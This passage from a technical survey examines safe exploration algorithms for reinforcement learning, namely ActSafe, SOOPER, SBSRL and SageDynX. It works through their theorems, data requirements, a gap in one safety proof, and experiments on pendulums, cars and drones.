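|J(π, f′) − J(π, f)| ≤ (T C / σ₀) · E[Σ ‖f′(x, u) − f(x, u)‖],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode.

This is because noise blurs small differences between the models. If their predictions of the next state differ by much less than σ₀, their distributions of next states almost coincide. The chance that the difference matters at a given step is at most about ‖f′ − f‖/σ₀, and when it does matter, it can change the remaining cost by at most T C.

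The running example is a pole on a cart, with four state variables. Its episodes last 100 steps, the noise is 0.1, the cost is at most 1 per step, and the budget is 5. If the model is wrong by 0.0001 at every step, the bound on the error in expected cost is 10, twice the budget. For the bound to be 1, the model's error at each step can be at most 0.00001, a ten-thousandth of the noise.

The bound is so strict because it assumes that any deviation could lead to the highest possible cost for the rest of the episode. A policy that stabilises the system would correct most deviations, but the bound doesn't account for this. The bound also gets worse as the noise shrinks. Vignola and colleagues note that one could use Lipschitz constants instead of Gaussian noise, but the required data would then grow exponentially with episode length. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, an error can grow by a factor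 of about 80 million in 100 steps.

### ActSafe: explore first, perform later

ActSafe starts with a set of policies that are already known to be safe. In its first stage it ignores the reward and repeats these steps:

1. For each policy in the safe set, find P, its highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics.
2. Add every policy π for which some policy π′ in the set satisfies P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.
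3. From the safe set, choose the policy whose run could pass through the most uncertain states and actions.
4. Run this policy for one episode and update the model.

After n* episodes, the learner turns to the reward. It chooses the safe policy that earns the most under the worst plausible dynamics.

D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the expected cost can rise if π replaces π′. It is the sum of the differences between the two policies' actions over an episode, multiplied by L_c + T C L_f/σ₀, with a cap on each term. L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The true cost of π′ is at most P(π′), and the true cost of π is at most D(π, π′) higher than that of π′, so π is within budget. By induction, every policy that the learner adds is also within budget.

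Suppose both Lipschitz constants in the example are 1 and a starting policy has a worst-case cost of 4. The remaining margin of 1 is enough to certify policies whose actions differ from the starting policy's by up to about 0.00001. The learner can then calculate a new policy's worst-case cost and expand again from there. At this rate, it would need about 10,000 expansions to change an action by 0.1.

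In step 3, the learner assumes the plausible dynamics under which the run would be most informative. If the real run is less informative, the model was wrong about where the policy would lead, and the new data help correct it.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs is within budget. After n* episodes, the final policy also earns within ε of the best policy that H expansions could reach if the dynamics were known to accuracy ε. The required n* grows in proportion to

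(H + 1) T⁶ γ β⁴ / ε²,

where γ is the information gain and β the factor in the model's error bounds. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies n* by at least 64. In the example, take ε = 1, a reward of at most 1 per step and an initial model uncertainty of 1. Even if γ stayed at 20 and β at 4, the theorem would require about 4 × 10²¹ episodes just to find the best of the starting policies, with no expansion at all. (This figure uses the constant from the proof, which includes a division by the noise level. The theorem as printed leaves it out.)

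The theorem gives no guarantee about the reward during those n* episodes. A delivery drone running ActSafe would use them to fly safely to wherever its model is least certain, whether or not that helps with deliveries. This stage exists because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that policy is safe.

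As and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm is difficult to implement in continuous spaces. Their practical version replaces step 2 with a direct search for policies whose worst-case expected cost is at most d. Such policies are still safe, but the practical version only approximates the worst case.

### SOOPER: keep a running total and switch in time

Wendl and colleagues object that a learner with ActSafe's guarantee may perform arbitrarily badly throughout the first stage. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward from the first episode. It has a backup policy that meets the budget under all initially plausible dynamics. Before each action u in state x, it checks whether

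c_past + γᵗ Q(x, u) < d.

Here γ is the discount factor, not the information gain, and c_past is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q(x, u) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes action u and then follows the backup policy. If the sum is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2, and the discounted estimate is 2.5. The sum is 4.5, so the learner goes ahead. If the cost later reaches 3 and the estimate is 2.2, the sum is 5.2 and the backup policy takes over.

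An exact worst-case Q would again require a search over all plausible dynamics. SOOPER avoids it by simulating the backup policy in the average model and adding a penalty of λ‖σ(x, u)‖ to the cost of each step, where σ(x, u) is the model's uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst case if

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √q) β / σ₀,

where q is the number of state variables. (C has to be at least as large as the kernel's maximum as well as the maximum cost.) In the example, with γ = 0.99, β = 4 and a kernel maximum of 1, λ is 11,880. An uncertainty of only 0.00001 at every step would then add about 12 to the estimate, more than twice the budget. The learner would hand over to the backup policy at the first step of every episode until the uncertainty fell to a few millionths. The penalty makes Q easy to compute, but at its theoretical size it is far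 too cautious. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues tried different values of λ.

### A gap in the safety proof

The argument for SOOPER's safety resembles the one for return plans. When an action passes the test, the estimate already includes the cost of switching to the backup policy immediately afterwards. Wendl and colleagues conclude that the expected cost of the whole episode is within budget, but this does not follow, because the learner decides whether to switch after seeing the noise.

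Suppose a drone has a perfect model and a budget of 1. Half the time, a gust soon after take-off pushes it into a position where it will have a cost of 1.8 whatever it does. Otherwise, the backup policy has no cost and a faster route has a cost of 0.9. Averaged over both cases, the backup policy's expected cost is 0.9, which is within budget. If there is no gust, the faster route passes the test because its cost of 0.9 is less than 1. The learner therefore has a cost of 1.8 in half its runs and 0.9 in the other half, an average of 1.35, which is over budget.

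The rule lets runs with lower costs than expected incur more cost later, although their low costs were already needed to offset runs with higher costs. A weaker guarantee holds if the model is calibrated. A run that never switches to the backup policy has an actual cost of at most d, so the expected cost exceeds d by at most the overshoot in the runs that do switch, averaged over all runs. In the drone example, the overshoot is 0.8 in half the runs, or 0.4 on average, so the expected cost can't exceed 1.4. If each step's noise changes the estimate only slightly, the excess is small.

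One possible fix is to count only the expected cost that the learner's actions add to the backup policy's. The drone's backup policy leaves 0.1 of the budget free, and the faster route would add 0.9, so the learner would not take that route. This rule keeps the expected cost within budget when the dynamics are known, but with a learned model, the learner would need bounds on the added cost.

### Planning in a world that ends at the switch

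SOOPER trains its policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the backup policy, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's remaining reward. Because the cost limit is built into the simulation, the planning problem has no separate constraint, and standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

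Suppose a route would earn 10 from the current state, while the backup policy's detour would earn 4. If the route immediately triggers the switch to the backup policy, the learner gets only 4 in the simulation. It therefore has an incentive to look for a route that earns more than 4 without triggering the switch.

The learner also receives a bonus for passing through uncertain states. Part of this bonus encourages it to look for higher rewards. The other part encourages it to collect data that reduce the penalty in Q, so the rule blocks fewer safe actions. The learner pursues both aims together with the reward, so it doesn't need a separate exploration stage like ActSafe's.

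The result is a bound on regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Wendl and colleagues show that it grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the information gain after about N log N measurements. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the average loss per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows too, and the bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For a Matérn kernel with the standard rate, this requires a smoothness ν of more than three times the number of inputs, or more than 9 for the pendulum. For a squared exponential kernel and the pendulum, Γ^(7/2) grows like (ln N)^14. Ignoring constants, the bound is then smaller than N only after about 10⁶⁰ episodes.

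### What the regret bound assumes about the backup policy

The regret bound also requires that, from every state, the backup policy costs no more than the best policy. This is a much stronger requirement than being safe from the start of an episode. Suppose a car's backup policy is to brake in a straight line. With the poorest grip in the earlier example, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, braking leads to a collision, while the best policy steers around the obstacle at no cost. Even with a perfect model, the rule would stop the learner from following the best policy into this position, because the backup policy could not take over safely.

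If the premise fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that always allow the backup policy to take over without exceeding the budget. The learner may still improve a great deal, but it cannot learn manoeuvres that depend on skills the backup policy lacks.

The backup policy must also be random, with some chance of choosing any available action. When the rule stops the learner from trying the best policy's action, the proof relies on the backup policy for data about similar actions. This makes the constant in the bound enormous. It contains a factor of more than 10⁴² for a machine with two actions between −1 and 1 and a backup policy with a standard deviation of 0.2.

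A third difficulty is related to the gap in the safety proof. The regret bound relies on the expected total cost being below the budget by some minimum amount if the best policy hands over to the backup policy, whatever has happened in the run so far. Wendl and colleagues derive this margin from the best policy's average cost being below the budget. But a policy can meet the budget on average and still exceed it in unlucky runs. In those runs the rule would stop even the best policy, however much the learner knew. The regret bound therefore needs the minimum margin as an extra assumption.

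### SBSRL: test every policy on many possible machines

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, replaces the search over all plausible dynamics with a finite number of samples:

1. Before learning starts, draw M random functions from the Gaussian process. Each one is a possible version of the dynamics.
2. At the start of each episode, clip every sample to the model's current error bounds.
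3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the average model, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most d − Δ_ζ under every sample, and its run must pass through at least a given amount of uncertainty.
4. Run the policy for one episode and update the model.
5. When no policy meets both conditions, stop exploring and choose the final policy without the uncertainty condition.

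For safety, it is enough that one sample lies within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The expected cost under this sample then differs from the true cost by at most

Δ_ζ = ζ √q T² C / σ₀.

The learner does not know which sample is close to the true dynamics, so it imposes the limit on all of them. Clipping does not move the close sample farther from the true dynamics, because the true dynamics lie within the error bounds if the model is calibrated. The guarantee can fail if the error bounds are wrong or if no sample is close enough. Each of these has probability at most δ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

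The learner also always has a safe policy available, as long as Δ_ζ is smaller than Δ. By assumption, at least one starting policy is within budget by a margin of Δ under all initially plausible dynamics. The clipped samples remain among these dynamics, so this policy continues to pass the safety test.

### How many samples the theorem needs

The required number of samples depends on the chance that a single random function lies close to the true dynamics. Let φ(ζ), the *small-ball exponent*, be defined so that a random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)). If the true error of the prior model has a norm of at most B, the chance of staying within ζ of that error is smaller by a factor of at most exp(B²/2). This has to happen for all q state variables at once, so the chance for a whole sample is at least

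p = exp(−q (B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

At least one of M samples is close with probability 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With q = 4, B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, the chance for one state variable is e⁻² × e⁻³, or about 0.7 per cent. For all four it is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The theorem then requires about 1.45 billion samples, and the learner has to calculate the expected cost of every candidate policy under each of them. A better prior model, with B = 1, would reduce the number of samples to about 3.6 million. With twelve state variables and B = 2, it would be about 3 × 10²⁶.

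The theorem requires far more than 1.45 billion samples for the cart-pole in the running example. With a margin of Δ = 1, Δ_ζ must be below 1, so ζ must be below 0.000005. A random function with standard deviation 1 has only about a 4 in a million chance of being that close to zero at a single point, and being that close everywhere is even less likely. So φ(ζ) is at least 12.4, and the theorem requires more than 10²⁵ samples.

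Vignola and colleagues describe the number as a conservative worst-case bound and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice. With the 30 samples they used and the exponent of 20 from the first calculation, the theorem guarantees only about a 6 in 100 million chance that at least one sample is close enough.

### Exploration as a constraint

SOOPER's bonus for uncertainty has to be weighed against the reward, and Vignola and colleagues argue that choosing the weight takes careful tuning. SBSRL instead sets a minimum for the total uncertainty along a run. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the condition changes nothing. Otherwise the learner gives up some reward to collect data. The theorem sets the minimum at

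ε σ₀ / (2 G T β),

where G is the largest possible reward or cost per step.

The learner can stop once no safe policy reaches the minimum. At that point, the cost of every safe policy under each sample is within ε of its true cost, and the predicted rewards are accurate to within ε/2. The policy with the highest predicted reward therefore earns within ε of the best policy the learner could have reached through safe policies. Vignola and colleagues prove that the learner reaches this point after a finite number of episodes, which grows in proportion to the cube of the information gain divided by ε².

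In the example, with ε = 1, G = 1 and β = 4, the minimum is 0.000125 for a whole episode, or about a millionth per step. The learner may therefore stop only when it knows the dynamics almost perfectly in the region that safe policies usually visit, though the rest of the system can remain unknown. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but the proof of good performance requires this near-complete knowledge.

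### The three theorems compared

All three theorems assume Gaussian noise and a known norm bound B. The table lists what each one adds.

| Algorithm | Further premises | Promise | Unsolved computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Some policies known to be safe; Lipschitz dynamics and cost | Every episode within budget; a final policy within ε of the best reachable one; nothing about reward before that | The highest expected cost over all plausible dynamics, for infinitely many policies |
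| SOOPER | A random backup policy that is safe under all initially plausible dynamics and never costs more than the best policy; Lipschitz dynamics, reward and cost | Every episode within budget, though the proof has a gap; regret bounded by Γ^(7/2) √N | The best policy in the simulated world; a penalty λ that is both valid and small enough to use |
| SBSRL | A policy that is safe by a margin under all initially plausible dynamics; slowly growing information gain | Every episode within budget; a final policy within ε of the best reachable one, after finitely many episodes | The best policy under billions of sampled models, or many more |

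SBSRL comes closest to an algorithm that a computer could run exactly as its theorem describes, because it replaces an infinite search with a finite one. SOOPER has the most practical procedure and is the only one of the three with a bound on the reward lost during learning, but its safety proof needs repair.

### Experiments with Gaussian processes

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian process models on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. The learner explored for ten episodes without a reward and then used its model to plan how to swing the pole upright. ActSafe incurred no costs during exploration, unlike a version that planned with only the average model and OPAX, an algorithm that seeks out uncertainty without any safety constraint. In the pendulum task, ActSafe's runs covered most of the permitted region without leaving it. Because of its caution, ActSafe's final reward was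 lower than that of the two unsafe methods.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same two tasks, with five random seeds for each. In the pendulum task, the cost was the pendulum's angular speed, with a limit of 6. In the cart-pole task, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 1.5, and the learner also received recorded data so that it could start safely. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout both tasks, unlike a version that imposed the limit only on the average model. SBSRL also came close to the best possible reward, and on the pendulum it reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

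The comparison with the average model is good evidence that a learner should account for its model's uncertainty, but the experiments do not test the safety theorem. Vignola and colleagues used only 30 samples, and in the main runs they drew a new random prediction at every step, whereas the theorem requires each sample to be one fixed function throughout learning. Their planner penalized violations by a fixed amount instead of ruling them out. They also chose the minimum uncertainty by hand and kept it constant.

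A separate test compared the sampling methods. Using fixed functions, as in the theorem, gave about the same reward as drawing new predictions at every step, and neither method violated the cost limit. A third method, which drew new functions from the updated model before each episode, slightly exceeded the cart-pole's limit, by at most about 0.025 when averaged over the seeds. The test measured costs on only five runs per episode, so it could easily have missed a small excess in the expected cost or a rare failure with a high cost.

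One could also assume that the true dynamics are a random draw from the same distribution as the 30 samples. Then, if a policy chosen before the samples are drawn meets the limit under all 30, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about 10 per cent of such draws. Even this modest guarantee does not cover SBSRL's policies, because the learner chooses them to fit the samples. Vignola and colleagues reject this kind of guarantee because, like Fiedler and colleagues, they want one that holds for the machine's own fixed dynamics.

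## How far safe exploration can reach, and how much data it takes

The theorems on ActSafe and SBSRL guarantee a policy close to the best one the learner could reach through safe policies. This policy can be much worse than the best safe policy overall, because safe policies may form separate groups with only unsafe policies between them.

### Two safe speeds with a resonance between them

Suppose a motor turns a slightly unbalanced rotor, and a policy is simply a steady speed. At r times the resonant speed, the vibration settles at

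A(r) = r² / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²),

measured relative to its level at very high speeds. Let the damping ζ be 0.02 and the resonance lie at 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and suppose the bearings fail if A exceeds 10. At resonance A would be 25. All speeds up to about 957 rpm are safe, and so are all speeds above about 1,050 rpm.

A learner that starts at 500 rpm and relies on the Lipschitz rule can reach 957 rpm but no higher. Each test certifies an unbroken interval of speeds around the tested one. If L is correct, every speed in that interval is safe, so the interval cannot extend across the resonance. Vibration rises from 10 to 25 between 957 and 1,000 rpm, so L must be at least 0.35 per rpm. The safety margin is never more than 10, so a test certifies speeds at most 28 rpm away, while the unsafe range is more than 90 rpm wide. The same argument applies with several settings, where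 each test certifies a ball instead of an interval.

*BOATS* (2024) shows this happening to SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm from the section on error bounds. In the paper's example, the safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best one is 14. SafeOpt started in the lower interval and safely found the best setting there, but it never reached 14. It could have if its starting set had included settings near 14.

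"Optimal" in these theorems therefore means optimal within the starting island. If the rotor drives a pump that works best at 1,600 rpm, a learner that settles at 957 rpm still meets the theorem's guarantee.

### Ways across

The islands are separate only for a learner that can't predict far beyond the speeds it has tested. A learner that knows the formula for A(r), and lacks only the size of the imbalance, the damping and the resonant speed, can estimate all three from tests at low speed and then predict that 1,600 rpm is safe.

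The rotor still has to pass through 1,000 rpm on the way. Vibration takes time to build up, so a motor that accelerates fast enough can get through before A reaches 10, and operators of large turbines routinely do this. The islands therefore also depend on which policies the learner considers. If these include running the rotor up to a peak speed and straight back down, and the motor is strong enough, the learner can join the two islands by raising the peak in small safe steps from 900 to 1,600 rpm and then starting to hold the rotor there for longer.

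Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross between islands by watching the system during each trial. Their algorithm works in three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt on the starting island.
2. Start the system in different states to find out from which of them a known policy keeps it safe.
3. Try settings from anywhere, including ones that may be unsafe. If the state reaches the edge of the region found in stage 2, switch to a policy that is safe from there.

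If a trial in stage 3 ends without a switch, its setting is safe, and the learner can explore the new island from there. Baumann and colleagues used this method to tune two settings of the controller of a real Furuta pendulum. After 20 trials in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2, the learner searched globally. It had to break off most of the global trials, but it found a second island with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped throughout. A standard method without a safety guarantee needed only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another to find a similar controller, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

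The method finds the best policy overall only if that policy's whole run stays among states from which the learner has a known way to recover. It can therefore reach a safe policy even when unsafe policies lie between it and the ones already known to be safe, but it can't reach safe states that are cut off by unsafe ones. The experimenter must also be able to start the system in many different states.

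### Exploring without resets

Most of the methods so far need such resets. SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, begins every episode from a fixed distribution of starting states, and the 2017 theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes the learner can measure at any safe state it chooses. Neither is possible for a drone in flight. Prajapat, Köhler, Zeilinger and Krause remove the need for resets in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025, revised 2026).

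Their learner explores in one continuous run. It has a safe set in which a known policy can keep the system for ever. Let w(x, u) be the width of the model's error bounds at a state and action. The learner repeats these steps:

1. Find a policy that, under all plausible dynamics, keeps the system within its limits for the next H steps and ends in the safe set. Under at least one of the plausible dynamics, the run must also pass through a state and action where w is at least ε_d.
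2. Run this policy and record the measurements where w is at least ε_c, a lower threshold.
3. Update the model, and continue from wherever the system is now.
4. Stop when no such policy exists.

The learner is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about information, in that its policy must be safe under all plausible dynamics but informative under at least one. If the policy had to reach an uncertain state under all plausible dynamics, the learner would often find no policy, especially early on, when it has the least data.

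### Why a missed target is still informative

The true dynamics may take the system somewhere other than the uncertain state it was aiming for. Suppose a drone heads for a spot where it knows little about the wind, and an unexpected wind carries it off course. The drone can miss its target by much only if its model was wrong somewhere on the route, and a calibrated model can be wrong only where its error bounds are wide. The drone has therefore still learned something about the wind in a place where its model was uncertain.

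The proof makes this exact by contradiction. Suppose w stayed below ε_c throughout the real run. Then the dynamics the learner planned with almost agree with the true dynamics along that run. Let η be the largest possible noise, L the Lipschitz constant of the system under the policy, and L_w the Lipschitz constant of w. At each step, the distance between the planned and the real state grows by a factor of at most L + L_w, and by at most ε_c + η on top of that. The real run therefore passes close to the planned uncertain state, and w cannot be much larger there than on the real run. It must be smaller than

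ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η) Σ (L + L_w)ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to H − 1. But the learner chose the plan because w was at least ε_d at that state. So the real run must include at least one measurement where w is at least ε_c.

Every round thus reduces the uncertainty by some minimum amount, and only a limited number of such rounds is possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks its limits, and exploration stops after at most n rounds, where

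n = C β² γ / ε_c² and C = 8H / ln(1 + H/σ₀²).

Here β is the factor in the error bounds, γ is the information gain and σ₀ is the noise level. With H = 31, σ₀ = ε_c = 0.001, β = 4 and γ = 20, the bound is about 4.6 billion rounds. At fifty steps a second, those rounds would take about 90 years, so this bound is no more practical than the earlier ones.

### How noise limits the result

When the learner stops, it has certified every policy that, under the true dynamics, ends in the safe set, stays at least ε inside the limits on states and actions, and belongs to the same island as the policies already certified.

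The proof depends on the last condition. If the learner had missed some policies on the island, one of them would lie right next to a certified policy. Since w is below ε_d along the certified policy, it is also small along this neighbour, and all plausible dynamics predict nearly the same run for it. The run stays at least ε inside the limits under one of these dynamics, so it stays inside them under all, and the learner would have certified the neighbour too. The argument does not extend to an island across a gap, because no policy there lies next to a certified one.

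The margin ε cannot be arbitrarily small, because noise makes the real run differ from the plan however good the model is. Its smallest value is proportional to η and depends heavily on whether the policy corrects deviations. One example has H = 31, η = ε_c = 0.001, L_w = 0.1 and an action that changes no faster than the state. If the policy shrinks deviations by 20 per cent per step (L = 0.8), the learner has to aim for an uncertainty ε_d of 0.003, and ε is about 0.13. If deviations instead grow by 10 per cent per step, ε_d is 0.28 and ε is more than 1,600. In a system with limits of ±1, a margin that large means the theorem guarantees only safety.

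### Learning only what the task requires

Exploring the whole region that the learner can reach safely is wasteful if the task uses only a small part of it. Prajapat and colleagues' second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares an optimistic and a pessimistic reward after updating its model, and stops exploring when they are close enough. The optimistic reward is the highest that any policy could earn under the most favourable plausible dynamics, and the pessimistic reward is one that the learner can already guarantee with a policy known to be safe.

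Suppose the optimistic reward is 100 and the pessimistic reward is 70. A better policy may exist, so the learner looks for informative measurements, for instance near the path with the optimistic reward of 100. Later the optimistic reward is 92 and the pessimistic reward is 90. No policy on the island with the required margin can earn more than 92, so the learner loses at most 2 in reward by stopping, even if it knows little about the rest of the island. SageDynX also saves time by replanning as soon as it has a useful measurement. It always keeps a plan for returning to the safe set but seldom has to use it.

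The theorem guarantees that the system is safe at all times and that exploration ends within the same n rounds. It also guarantees that the final policy's reward over a fixed number of steps is within a fixed multiple of ε of the best. "Best" again means best among the policies on the island that keep the margin.

A learner can control a nonlinear system safely and almost optimally without identifying it fully. For example, a loose cable might pull on a pendulum only when the pendulum leans more than 20 degrees. The learner can stop without discovering the cable if its optimistic estimate of the reward for leaning further is no higher than the reward it already gets. Otherwise, it has to explore further, provided it can do so safely. In the worst case, the task depends on every part of the region the learner can safely reach, so the learner has to explore all of it.

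The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within ε_c from the beginning. The learner needs this accuracy to move reliably to the best starting point for its final policy. Outside the safe set, it identifies only what the task requires, and it may learn nothing about the dynamics beyond the island. By contrast, exact measurements of a linear system can determine its behaviour everywhere.

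### The least data that any method needs

Prajapat and colleagues use a very simple control problem to show that there is a limit to how far a better algorithm could reduce the data needed. The next state is x(t+1) = f(u(t)) + w(t), which depends only on the action u(t) and the noise w(t), and the reward is the state itself. The permitted region is so large that its limits never matter. To control this system well, the learner has to find the action u that maximizes f(u), using noisy measurements of f.

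This is a *Gaussian process bandit* problem, and Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, had already proved how much data it takes. Their proof uses a function that is almost flat except for one bump of height 2ε, and a learner that misses the bump loses more than ε. If the bump has width v and there are d inputs, it can be in about (1/v)^d places. Checking one place takes about σ₀²/ε² measurements, because the bump is small compared with the noise.

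The norm bound B limits how narrow the bump can be. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, v can be as small as about (ε/B)^(1/ν), and the learner needs at least about

(σ₀²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν)

measurements. The squared exponential kernel allows only much smoother functions, so there are fewer places to hide a bump, and the number becomes

(σ₀²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2).

Any method that controls all systems with a norm of at most B must also control this simple one, so it needs at least as much data. Prajapat and colleagues state the result with d as the number of state variables, but in their proof f depends only on the action, so d is the number of action variables. For a drone with twelve state variables and four motors, the proof supports d = 4.

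The table shows how the bounds grow for B = 1, σ₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and ν = 2.5. It leaves out constants, which also depend on d, so the growth is more meaningful than the individual numbers.

| Action variables | Squared exponential | Matérn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 630 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 160,000 |
| 7 | 21,000 | 40 million |
| 20 | 430 million | 10¹⁸ |

Improving accuracy also takes more data as the number of action variables, d, grows. With the Matérn kernel, halving ε multiplies the data needed by about 5 for one action variable, 12 for four and 1,000 for twenty.

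For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX's bound has the same form as the lower bound, but with the logarithm raised to the power 2d instead of d/2. Prajapat and colleagues conclude that their method is close to optimal for some kernels. This is fair as a description of how the data grow as ε shrinks, since both bounds are 1/ε² times a power of a logarithm. But with d = 4 and B/ε = 100, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in SageDynX's.

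The gap is larger for the Matérn kernel. With three inputs, ν = 2.5 and the information gain rate given earlier, SageDynX's bound grows like (1/ε)⁸ and the lower bound like (1/ε)^3.2. Halving ε multiplies SageDynX's bound by 256 and the lower bound by about 9. Part of this gap probably comes from the analysis rather than the algorithm. According to *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), later work has narrowed the corresponding gap for bandits.

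The lower bound on data comes from requiring near-optimal control when little is known about f. It would also apply to a learner that ignored safety, because the limits in the simple problem never matter. A learner that only has to stay safe needs no data, because it can follow its starting policy forever. The bound is also for the worst function in a very large class, and someone who knows the form of the equations can rule out most of the places where a bump could be.

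### Car racing and drone flight

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated car that had to follow a line around a track, and on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart shape in a constant wind. In both tasks, the learner was given a short list of functions (*features*) that could appear in the equations and had to estimate only their weights.

| | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables and actions | 4 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
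| Features | 9 | 21 |
| Measurements before the start | 64 | 256 |
| Length of a time step | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |
| Steps planned ahead | 31 | 31 |
| Sampled dynamics | 15 | 15 |

The experiments compared SageDynX with a learner that never updated its model and with one that explored before pursuing the task. The second learner explored for 1,000 steps with the car and 500 with the drone. Regret here measures how far the car or drone was from where a controller with full knowledge would have been. Averaged over ten random seeds, SageDynX's total regret was about a tenth of either competitor's in both tasks. SageDynX strayed from the best path while gathering data at the start, then moved closer to it. Planning took about 32 milliseconds for the car, fast enough for its 60-millisecond steps.

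This is good evidence for learning only what the task requires, since the two-stage learner lost most of its reward on data it might not have needed. The evidence on safety is weaker. Neither the car nor the drone broke a limit, but with ten runs per task, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent per run. The learner was also given lists of features, so it did not face the hard case described by the lower bound. In a third test, it had no such list and controlled a pendulum using a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. It again had much lower regret than a learner that did not update its model, but a pendulum has only one action variable.

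The 256 initial measurements for the drone and the 27 for the pendulum each formed a grid over the whole permitted region. On a real machine, someone would have to collect these data at extreme angles and speeds before safe exploration began. The car's initial data came from near its starting state, which is more realistic.

### What the premises demand

The noise must be bounded, and the learner must know the largest possible disturbance. Gaussian noise has no maximum, but it is unlikely to exceed six standard deviations even in a million steps, so a designer can use that as the bound. The margin ε is proportional to this bound, so allowing for a rare gust reduces what the learner can achieve, even if the gust never occurs during learning. Prajapat and colleagues suggest accepting a small risk at each step instead, which would weaken the safety guarantee.

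A known policy must keep the system inside a **known safe set** under all plausible dynamics and all possible noise. For the pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues constructed this set by sampling possible dynamics and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them. For the drone, the set consisted of states near zero velocity. This is reasonable for a drone that can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and would need another set, such as the states in a circular holding pattern.

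The controllability assumption requires that, under all plausible dynamics, the learner can steer the system from any state in the safe set to any other within a fixed time, without leaving the set. This replaces resets, because the learner must itself bring the system to wherever the next experiment begins. The assumption fails if any part of the state can change in only one direction, such as the charge of the drone's battery during flight.

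Step 1, the planning problem, requires a search over all policies and all plausible dynamics. In Prajapat and colleagues' experiments, the learner checked its plans against only 15 sampled dynamics, or 50 for the pendulum. The theory requires an extra safety margin to cover dynamics the samples miss, but they left it out and adjusted the number of samples by hand. Their plans were also fixed sequences of actions without feedback, so a plan could not correct deviations that occurred while it was running.

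As with other return plans, a poor search does not make the system less safe. But standard solvers search only near their starting guess, so they can miss informative policies elsewhere. The learner may then stop exploring too early, and its final policy may be far from the best on the island.

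## From the theorems to neural networks and robots

The theorems on ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL assume a Gaussian process model, which is too slow for many robots. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so 25,000 measurements take about 15,600 times as long as 1,000. Vignola and colleagues had 25,000 measurements for their race car, and their model of it has 45 inputs. Complex systems also need models with a greater capacity to represent them, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026). All three algorithms therefore also have neural-network versions, which keep the outline of each algorithm but change most of the steps on which the proofs rely.

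| Step | In the proofs | In the neural-network versions | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding the model's error | A proved bound βσ | The spread of several networks' predictions | All the networks make the same mistake |
| Penalising uncertainty | A weight λ calculated from β and the noise | A weight chosen by trial | The learner underestimates costs |
| Finding the worst case | All plausible dynamics | A few networks, or an average prediction plus a penalty | The machine behaves worse than any of them |
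| Sampling the dynamics (SBSRL) | Billions of samples or more | Five networks | No network resembles the machine |
| Choosing a policy | An exact solution | Gradient steps on estimated costs | The policy exceeds the budget even in the model |
| Starting safely | A policy known to be safe | A warm-up period, a simulator or recorded data | Accidents happen before the safe phase begins |

Vignola and colleagues call their neural-network version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

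### When networks agree and are wrong

An *ensemble* consists of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks learn almost the same function where data are plentiful, but tend to differ elsewhere. The standard deviation of their predictions replaces σ.

The theorems assume that the model's uncertainty is calibrated, but an ensemble of neural networks doesn't guarantee this, because the spread of its predictions can be smaller than their error. Suppose five networks predict a car's next speed as 1.9, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 and 2.1 metres per second. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.07. If the car has reached an icy patch and its true speed is 2.5, the average prediction is off by 0.5, about seven times the standard deviation.

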